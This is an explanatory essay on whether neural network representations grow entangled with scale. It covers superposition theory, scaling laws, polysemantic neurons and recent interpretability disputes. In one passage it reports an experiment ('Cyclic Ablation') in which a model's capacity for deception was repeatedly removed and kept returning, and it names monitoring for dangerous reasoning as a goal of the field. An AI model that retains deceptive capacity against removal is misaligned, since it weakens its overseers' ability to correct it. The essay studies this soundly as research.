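# Whether neural network representations become entangled and non-decomposable as models scale

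## The claim and what it would take to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the network's errors. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and nobody decides in advance which will hold French grammar and which will hold chemistry. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, consists of finding where a network stores such knowledge.

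Some researchers suspect that neural networks become impossible to decompose as they grow, meaning that nobody could describe them as a set of parts that people can understand and change separately. On their view, a more capable network mixes its knowledge more thoroughly, until no part serves only one ability. Removing or editing a part would then disturb unrelated abilities, and reading a part would pick them up too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning and editing their weights among the field's main goals, and both are much easier if networks can be at least partly decomposed.

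### The vocabulary

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Its loss measures how wrong those predictions are on average, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. Lower is better for both. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that is often several thousand long.

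Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP. The hidden units of the MLP are called neurons, as in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). A neuron outputs a single number, its activation. It adds this activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes. Each neuron therefore always changes the stream along the same line, by an amount that depends on its activation.

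A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The residual stream is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature may correspond to a direction in that space, in which case the network represents the property more strongly the further the point lies along that direction. Ablation means switching off or removing a component of the model to see what it can no longer do.

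Scale covers both the size of the model and the amount of training data. Model size includes the number of parameters (weights), the width (how many numbers each layer handles) and the depth (the number of layers). Developers tend to increase all of these at once, so a trend "with scale" can rarely be attributed to only one of them.

### An old worry

The idea that networks mix their contents is older than large models, and its first advocates considered the mixing an advantage. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local representations, in which one unit (the older word for a neuron) stands for one entity, with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this into a hypothesis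 about intuitive thought in general, in which concepts are patterns and no single unit carries the meaning of a word.

Distributed representations were attractive because they generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the change in weights automatically raises its estimate that gorillas like onions too. When the two items are unrelated, the same spillover is an error called interference. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that giving every item a pattern at right angles to all the others eliminates interference, but also eliminates the automatic generalisation.

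They also ran an early ablation on their small network, which had learned to map 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units with 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly on several unrelated words, whereas a local scheme would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

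Further training turned out to be far more damaging. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made the problem famous. They trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the facts that involve a two. Within one to five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right. French attributed the forgetting to overlap between internal representations. Methods that made the hidden patterns sparser, with only a few units active at a time, reduced the forgetting but also tended to make the network generalise less well.

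It is doubtful how far this carries over to a modern language model. The addition network was tiny and had no training before it was given its two sets of facts. French also reports that when other researchers first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference, because the new examples resembled the old ones. A language model already trained on much of the internet seems closer to that case.

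### The argument in four steps

The modern worry is usually a mixture of observations and forecasts. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Unrelated concepts share components.
2. The sharing grows with scale.
3. Removing a component therefore damages unrelated abilities.
4. Editing, interpreting and controlling models therefore get harder as they grow.

The best-known recent hypothesis similar to this claim is the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). It holds that ordinary training tends to split single concepts into redundant pieces and entangle those pieces with unrelated ones. This is a more modest claim than the four-step argument, because Kumar and colleagues doubt that scaling will repair a network's internal organisation but do not claim that scaling makes it worse.

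Until recently, researchers largely agreed that unrelated concepts share components in neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, because single neurons and heads appear to respond to several kinds of feature. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the classic evidence and that most neurons are now understandable. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, responded sharply and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

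Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Earlier researchers mostly studied which inputs make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may fire on many unrelated texts but contribute only one concept each time, so both findings can be right.

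A recent experiment directly tests whether shared representations lead to collateral damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul and Rudner (2026) trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using a technique that let them control how far each model separated biology from other knowledge. They then applied three standard methods for removing the biology knowledge. At the same level of forgetting, the best-separated models lost roughly a quarter as much other knowledge under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. Since the data and the removal methods stayed the same, the mixing itself must have caused some of the damage.

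Other results are mixed. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method that lowered accuracy on 23 of 24 targeted language tasks in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with only a small decline in its overall capability score, though perplexity rose more, especially for writing-heavy tasks. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), experimenters repeatedly removed a model's capacity for deception, but the model kept regaining it, and its general command of language got steadily worse. Most of that decline came while the model was regaining the capacity, so the recovery may have caused more of it than the removals did.

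Large models could be harder to edit, interpret and control simply because they contain more. A complete account of a larger model would take longer even if every part had exactly one job. Researchers who find large models harder to work with therefore still have to show that the difficulty comes from entanglement rather than from the amount the models contain.

### Four things "entangled" can mean

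Much of the disagreement comes from one word doing several jobs. The table separates the four commonest meanings.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | The directions for two features are not at right angles, so one feature leaks into the reading of the other | The cosine of the angle between directions (0 at a right angle, 1 when they coincide), or the error in reading one feature while the other is active |
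| Polysemantic neurons | One neuron responds to, or contributes, several unrelated things | The share of neurons whose triggering texts, or whose contributions, fall into unrelated groups |
| Fractured and cross-wired mechanisms | One concept has several separate mechanisms for different contexts, and these also affect unrelated concepts | Vary a single weight and watch what changes in the output; or test whether knowledge available in one context is available in another |
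| Functional entanglement | Changing the part that serves one ability also changes an unrelated ability | The loss on unrelated tasks after an intervention, at a fixed level of success on the target |

A network can have one of these properties without the others. In language models, for example, fracture appears as knowledge that a model can use in one context but not in another. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) collects cases, including models that recite a fact in a Wikipedia-like passage but fail to produce it when asked about it. This is a kind of separation, and it makes a fact hard to edit because the editor has to find every copy, whereas damage to one copy may leave the others working.

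Functional entanglement is easy to confuse with good design. Kumar and colleagues' ideal network stores addition once and uses it for bricks, apples and calculus. Ablating addition in such a network would lower performance on all three tasks, but only because they all use addition. To show entanglement in the worrying sense, an ablation has to damage *unrelated* abilities, and researchers must decide which abilities count as unrelated before they run the test. If they define "unrelated" too broadly, any network that reuses anything will look entangled.

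### A mixed code in two neurons

The step from shared components to shared damage looks obvious, but it isn't valid as it stands, and a very small example is enough to show why. Take two neurons, A and B, and two concepts: that a text is in French, and that it is about chess. Let *f* and *c* be the strength of each concept, from 0 to 1, and suppose the network sets

A = *f* + *c*  
B = *f* − *c*

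Both neurons respond to both concepts, so each is polysemantic. Later layers can still recover the concepts exactly, since half the sum of A and B is *f* and half the difference is *c*. On a French text about chess, where *f* and *c* are both 1, ablating neuron A by setting it to zero reduces both readings from 1 to 0. An experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time would therefore report severe entanglement.

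But the pair (A, B) is also a point in a plane. French moves the point along the direction (1, 1) and chess moves it along (1, −1), and these directions are at right angles. Deleting the component along (1, 1) changes the point from (*f* + *c*, *f* − *c*) to (*c*, −*c*). This removes French and leaves chess unchanged, because half the sum of the coordinates is now 0 and half the difference is still *c*. The two experiments use the same network and differ only in the choice of axes, or basis, so "decomposable" always means decomposable into parts of some stated kind.

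Sometimes the directions for two concepts overlap, and no rotation of the axes will remove the overlap. If French lies along (1, 0) and chess along (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. Deleting the French direction turns a chess signal of strength 1 into (0, 0.8), and a later layer that measures along the original chess direction gets 0.64 instead of 1. This drop may not change the model's behaviour. If the later layer only checks that the reading is above 0.5, the model's output on chess stays the same. A layer that ignored the first number and multiplied the second by 1.25 would read chess perfectly both before and after the deletion. Weighted sums like these cannot recover every concept exactly once there are more concepts than dimensions, the condition that researchers have studied in the toy model of superposition.

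The choice of axes in a real network is not entirely free. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, so the neuron axes take part in the computation in a way that rotated axes do not. Neurons may also be a better choice than people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not line up with neurons, yet find that MLP neurons describe a computation as sparsely as the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. Kumar and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had used the wrong axes. They varied the weights of their small image-drawing networks along random directions as well as one at a time, and the images from the conventionally trained networks still changed in a disorderly way. That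 is a fair answer for those networks, which each draw a single picture.

### What "grows with scale" could mean

Three reasonable measures of entanglement can give three different trends for the same two models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a small model represents 1,000 concepts and 1% of all pairs overlap enough to matter, while a larger model represents 10,000 concepts and 0.1% of pairs do. Going from the small model to the larger one, the chance that two given concepts interfere falls tenfold, the total number of interfering pairs rises from about 5,000 to about 50,000, and the average number of concepts that interfere with any one concept stays at about ten.

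inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* covers 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold because the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons. The falling share supports hopes for sparse models, but the number matters more to someone who has to read through the neurons behind a prediction. Neither figure measures entanglement directly, since a model could use many neurons per token even if each neuron had only one function.

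There is little direct evidence on the trend. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a clear internal mechanism for working out the intermediate answer in a two-step problem, while the 2-billion-parameter version has a weak and noisy one. This runs against the idea that mixing grows with scale, but it compares only two models on one type of problem. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) plots an "entanglement index" for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models built for this sort of comparison, and finds no systematic trend (a rank correlation of 0.37, with *p* = 0.49). Six models are too few to show that there is no trend. The index also measures how closely the representations a model uses to read text are tied to those it uses to write it, which is not a property in the table above.

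A fair test would use one definition of "entangled" and one way of counting across models that differ in size but share their training data and design. For functional entanglement, the interventions would also have to be equally successful at removing their targets, because a method that barely removes its target will do little damage to anything else. Wybitul and Rudner met most of these conditions, but all six of their models are the same size. Their experiment is good evidence that mixing causes damage, but it doesn't show whether mixing increases with model size.

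## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Overlapping directions have the best-developed theory of the four meanings of "entangled", because some of the overlap follows from geometry alone. A space with *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than *m* features as directions must let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the features that overlap interfere with one another.

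Most of the theory concerns one component of scale, the width *m*. It is fairly clear about how the interference from a single feature changes as width grows, but much less clear about how the total interference changes.

### Anthropic's toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when training leads a network to overlap its features. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, needed a network whose features they knew in advance, so they made up the data. Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter one and then tries to restore it:

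1. It multiplies *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get *h* = *Wx*, a list of only *m* numbers. Column *i* of the matrix, *W*ᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*.
2. It measures how far *h* lies along each feature's direction, which amounts to multiplying by *W*ᵀ (the same matrix turned on its side), and adds an adjustable number for each feature, the bias *b*.
3. It applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The output is *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

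Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on important features counting for more.

In the simplest experiment, the network has five features and two dimensions. When the features are nearly always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more than two, no matter how sparse the features are.

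Two forces explain the difference. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *I* is a feature's importance and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which rises with the square of each overlap, and in a purely linear network it always cancels the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU removes part of this cost. If only one feature is active, any feature pointing the opposite way gets a negative reading, and the ReLU turns that into zero, which is correct. A slightly negative bias removes small positive errors in the same way, though it also shaves a little off the readings of features that really are active.

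*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example in which two features share a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network recovers the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). These values are exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each. The expected squared error is therefore 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

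In the same example, a probe that can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations recovers at most half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A poor score from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues found that in a toy model with many equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. The number of features per dimension therefore didn't change with width, but it rose as features became rarer. This could matter as training datasets grow. Language models can produce facts about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and more training data probably contains more features this rare.

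Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the neat geometric shapes would. Superposition nevertheless became the standard explanation of why single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated features, though Cammarata now disputes that explanation.

### Weak and strong superposition

A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition partly explains this pattern. They took Anthropic's toy model, gave it 10,240 features with unequal frequencies, and trained it at widths from 8 to 1,024. They controlled the amount of superposition using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights during training. Weight decay pushed the network towards dropping features. Reversing it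 pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network kept them all.

Under weak superposition, a network with *m* dimensions represents roughly the *m* most frequent features and ignores the rest. The loss is then close to the total frequency of the ignored features, so the data alone determines how the loss depends on *m*. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). If the frequencies follow some other curve, the loss may not follow a power law.

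Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from the overlaps. Here geometry sets a floor. If *v* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, and *v* is larger than *m*, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((*v* − *m*) / (*m*(*v* − 1)))

where overlap means the cosine of the angle between two directions, ignoring its sign. The proof is short. Write all the overlaps in a *v*-by-*v* table, with 1s down the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues (the numbers that describe how much it stretches space in each of its principal directions) add up to *v*, and at most *m* of them are above zero. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues are equal, at *v*/*m* each, which gives *v*²/*m*. Subtracting the *v* ones on the diagonal and dividing by the *v*(*v*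 − 1) remaining entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (*v* − *m*)/(*m*(*v* − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that average.

Three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, meet the bound exactly because the formula gives 0.5 and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√*m* and barely depends on the number of features. With 1,000 dimensions, going from 10,000 features to 100,000 raises the bound only from 0.0300 to 0.0315.

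An overlap adds its square to the loss, so Liu and colleagues expected the loss to fall as 1/*m*. In the toy model it did, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. Among networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss.

The result has limits even in the toy model. Only about *m*²/2 features can keep their overlaps near the minimum, and the network packs any others together with larger overlaps. When a few features are far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), the exponent rises from 1 to about 2(α − 1).

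Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the language-model head as its direction. The head is the last matrix in the network, and it turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and these models are at most several thousand numbers wide, yet no token's row was close to zero, which is strong superposition by the toy model's definition. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*, but Liu and colleagues did not fit a line because the data were noisy. They also fitted the models' losses on four collections of text and found that the part of the loss that depends on width falls as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for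 Chinchilla, another series of language models, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

### How much noise a reading gets

Interference depends on both the size of each overlap and how many features are active at the same time. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a formula for the combined noise, which it calls crosstalk. If *k* features are active at strength 1, each shifts the reading of an unrelated feature by about 1/√*m*, up or down at random. These independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with √*k*, and the noise on one reading is about √(*k*/*m*).

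The typical overlap is 0.031 in a layer 1,024 numbers wide and 0.011 in one 8,192 wide. Suppose each layer stores 100,000 features, and a later layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

| | Width 1,024, 50 active features | Width 8,192, 50 active features | Width 8,192, 400 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Noise on one reading | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
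| Absent features that read as present | about 1,200 | almost none | about 1,200 |
| Error if every overlap pushes the same way | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

With 50 active features in each layer and a signal of 1, the noise is 0.22 in the narrower layer and 0.08 in the wider one. If there are 100,000 features in total, noise of 0.22 produces around 1,200 false alarms alongside 50 real detections, while noise of 0.08 produces almost no false alarms. But if the wider layer has 400 active features, it is as noisy as the narrower one, because active features and width have both grown eightfold.

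The false-alarm counts assume that the noise follows a bell curve, which Guo and colleagues say overstates how often large errors pass the threshold. A network can also reduce false alarms by raising its threshold. The exact counts matter less than the comparison between the columns, which shows that noise on a typical reading gets worse with scale only if the number of simultaneously active features grows faster than width.

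Nobody seems to have a good count of active features across model sizes. The closest figure is probably inneratom-ai's twentyfold rise in neurons needed per token, but that figure is for neurons rather than features, and the models compared differ in depth as well as width.

The √(*k*/*m*) formula relies on errors cancelling, but someone who picks inputs deliberately may be able to make them add up. The last row of the table shows the error in that case, which is 4.4 for the wide layer with 400 active features and 1.6 for the narrow one. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and others that is consistent with this pattern. A single linear readout that must work for *every* combination of *k* active features needs a width nearly proportional to *k*², so eight times as many active features would require about 64 times the width. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of an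 activation can work with a width roughly proportional to *k*. A larger model could therefore be as easy to read as a smaller one on ordinary text, but harder to read with a simple probe on text chosen to cause errors.

### From partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues set the degree of superposition by hand. Guo and colleagues instead examined how much superposition the toy model learns at different widths. They gave it 10,000 equally important and frequent features, with about 50 active in each input.

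In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though nothing in the data distinguished them. One group got directions of normal length and the other got almost nothing. As width grew, the represented share rose steadily until, at a critical width, every feature had a direction. This happens because leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, while representing it adds crosstalk, which shrinks as the network widens and grows with the number of active features. The two losses balance at a width of roughly *k* × log(*n*/*k*), up to a constant factor, where *k* is the number of active features and *n* is the total. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that comes to about 265.

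Well below the critical width, the loss is proportional to the number of active features, *k*, and extra width barely reduces it. Well above the critical width, the loss is proportional to *k*²/*m*, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the width *m* halves the loss and doubling *k* nearly quadruples it.

Even the narrow networks, which represented only some of the features, used superposition, because they represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features per dimension rose with width, peaked around the critical width and then fell because there were no more features to add. Two researchers who each compared a small and a large model could therefore correctly report opposite trends if one worked below the peak and the other above it.

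Some real features occur more often than others. When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer, the network represented those last, so it had to be wider to represent every feature. The common features took up more of the space and had less crosstalk.

Language models show some sign of this transition. Guo and colleagues cite work by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that followed the same formula, the networks' loss plateaued at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to discarded features. Guo and colleagues haven't tested their predictions on other architectures, and their theory assumes that features are directions.

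### Does superposition get worse with size?

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower loss of larger models to the overlaps between features, each of which gets smaller as width increases. This is close to the reverse of the claim that superposition gets worse as models grow, which people sometimes infer from its link to scaling laws. All the models Liu and colleagues examined, from the smallest to the largest, were in strong superposition, so they did not observe models entering it as size increased.

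The common reading has some support, because room for features grows faster than width. By the *m*²/2 estimate, a layer 1,024 wide can hold about 520,000 features with near-minimal overlaps, or 512 per dimension, while a layer 8,192 wide can hold about 34 million, or 4,096 per dimension. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any selection from a family of simple logical functions. The limit on how many outputs such a network can handle grows as *m*²/log *m*, which is also faster than width. If training fills the available room, a larger model would have many more features per dimension *and* less interference between any two of them. Whether that counts as "more superposition" depends on the purpose, since the overlap matters more for removing one feature cleanly and the number of features matters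 more for listing them all.

It is unclear how far the evidence from real models supports even the optimistic half. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features, but the tokeniser fixes the number of tokens before training, so their measurements can't show whether the number of concepts inside a model grows faster than its width. They also cover only the output matrix. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of that matrix but don't show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. The predicted exponent also depends on the distribution of feature frequencies. Token frequencies fall in the range where the toy model predicts 1/*m*, but the frequencies of internal features could be quite different.

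The 1/*m* overlaps show that token directions in wide models are spread out rather than bunched together. They are weak evidence that training arranged the directions to limit interference, because directions chosen at random have the same mean squared overlap. The exponent isn't unique to superposition either. Liu and colleagues mention an older theory in which loss falls as 1/*m* because a wider network averages out the noise of many parts doing the same job, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their data require.

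Finally, models can grow in depth as well as width. Liu and colleagues note that developers seem to have added mostly depth between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters. If so, the benefit of extra width is less relevant to the largest models than the smooth curves suggest.

### Measurements inside real models

There is little direct evidence on how much internal features overlap, mainly because researchers first have to find the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, and its output depends on how it was trained. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applies this approach to every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. In one early MLP, about 21,000 of the autoencoder's features were active at least sometimes. The effective number was 5,600, and the compression 20-fold, by a measure that gives little weight to rarely used features. The effective number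 rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again later, so a single figure for the whole model would hide this variation. These results cover only one small model, so they can't show how overlap changes with size.

In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using groups of related words such as months and chemical elements. Representations were more dispersed in the larger models, and added noise disturbed them less. This only weakly supports the idea that width reduces interference, because the three models come from different families with different training data, and dispersion among an autoencoder's outputs is not the same as the angle between a model's own directions.

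The best causal evidence comes from much smaller networks. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) increased the number of neurons without increasing the number of non-zero weights, although the two normally grow together. They first trained a network with eight neurons to evaluate a logical formula of eight clauses, each requiring four particular inputs to be on. It reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split every neuron in two, divided its connections between the two new neurons, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and to 88.7% when it was random. Measures of overlap between the clauses fell as accuracy rose.

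The gains were largest when the original network had many clauses per neuron. In eight-neuron networks, the gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses, so extra neurons help only up to a point as the number of features grows. Kong and colleagues found similar improvements in image classifiers but did not test transformers.

Some overlap between features is useful, but all these studies treat it as harmful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models use the angles between features to encode how concepts are related and to share information between them. Hinton and colleagues made much the same point with their example of chimpanzees and gorillas. An average over all pairs of features mixes useful overlap with harmful interference, so a larger model might have more useful overlap and less interference with little change in the average.

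Small overlaps can also cause problems that don't show up in any single reading. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, examines the weights that connect features in one part of a network to features in another. When features overlap, some of these connections are by-products of the overlap and do no useful work. Researchers can avoid them by tracing only the connections that mattered for one particular input. Olah and colleagues regard these accidental connections as a central obstacle to describing what a model does across all inputs, because anyone reading the weights directly has to distinguish them from the real ones.

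## Polysemantic neurons: whether single units have one job

We can't infer how individual neurons behave from overlapping directions in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a transformer working near its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among its neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that saving space matters much more in the stream. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting MLP weights into working parts that found fewer parts than neurons, which suggests the model had enough neurons.

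Whether neurons are polysemantic, with several unrelated jobs each, is therefore a separate question. For several years, most researchers considered it settled that they are.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Researchers studied the neuron using feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. They found that it fired strongly for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

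Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also described a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal wherever there was room, so that later neurons could recover it. This was the field's original example of superposition in a trained network.

The deepest layers seemed the hardest to understand. Researchers thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

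Neurons in language models proved no easier to interpret in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

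Results like these led researchers to use sparse autoencoders to look for better units than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the same image classifier. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

### Larger vision models, same scores

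A network with more neurons could in principle give each feature its own, which would make large models easier to interpret than small ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine image models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

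They picked 767 units at random and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 crowd workers. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that made it fire most and nine that made it fire least, then chose which of two new images would make it fire more. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

When the example images were real photographs, workers scored about 80%, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Workers scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Their scores did not clearly improve with model size or the amount of training data, although the models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%.

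The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images in the main test were the ones that made the unit fire most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from slightly inside those extremes, at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell nearly to chance with synthetic images, so people could recognise what makes a unit fire most strongly but had little idea how it responds to other images.

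This is evidence against scale making neurons easier to interpret, but only weak evidence that scale makes them harder to interpret, because the models span only a 13-fold range of sizes and also differ in architecture. Zimmermann and colleagues also conceded that the models might already be interpretable and that researchers might lack the right method for explaining them. Three years later, one of the people behind the original evidence argued that the method was indeed the problem.

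### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire. The company sells interpretability products and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, has held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership, so it has a commercial interest in neurons being readable. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes the old results to weak tools and a flawed architecture.

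His group went back to neuron 4e:55 with a better version of feature visualisation, which kept the network's activations on synthetic images close to those on real images. They looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it. He reports that the neuron detects V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars both contain. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat all raise its activation, while round things such as balls and wheels lower it.

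Cammarata reinterprets the supposed dog neurons in the car circuit in a similar way. They seem to detect whether an object is facing the camera squarely, with matching left and right sides. InceptionV1's training images contained far more dogs than cars, so the old visualisations tended to look like dogs. He adds that no later neuron reads the combination that supposedly encoded the car, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

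The V-shape account predicts that the neuron will also respond to things that are neither cats nor cars, so it is more than a relabelling. But it shows only that two famous examples were probably wrong. To make a general case, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that had since been developed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

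He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them broadly legible at every size. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has several neurons that each respond to a particular kind. If this holds more widely, extra size makes neurons more specific, contrary to the entanglement claim.

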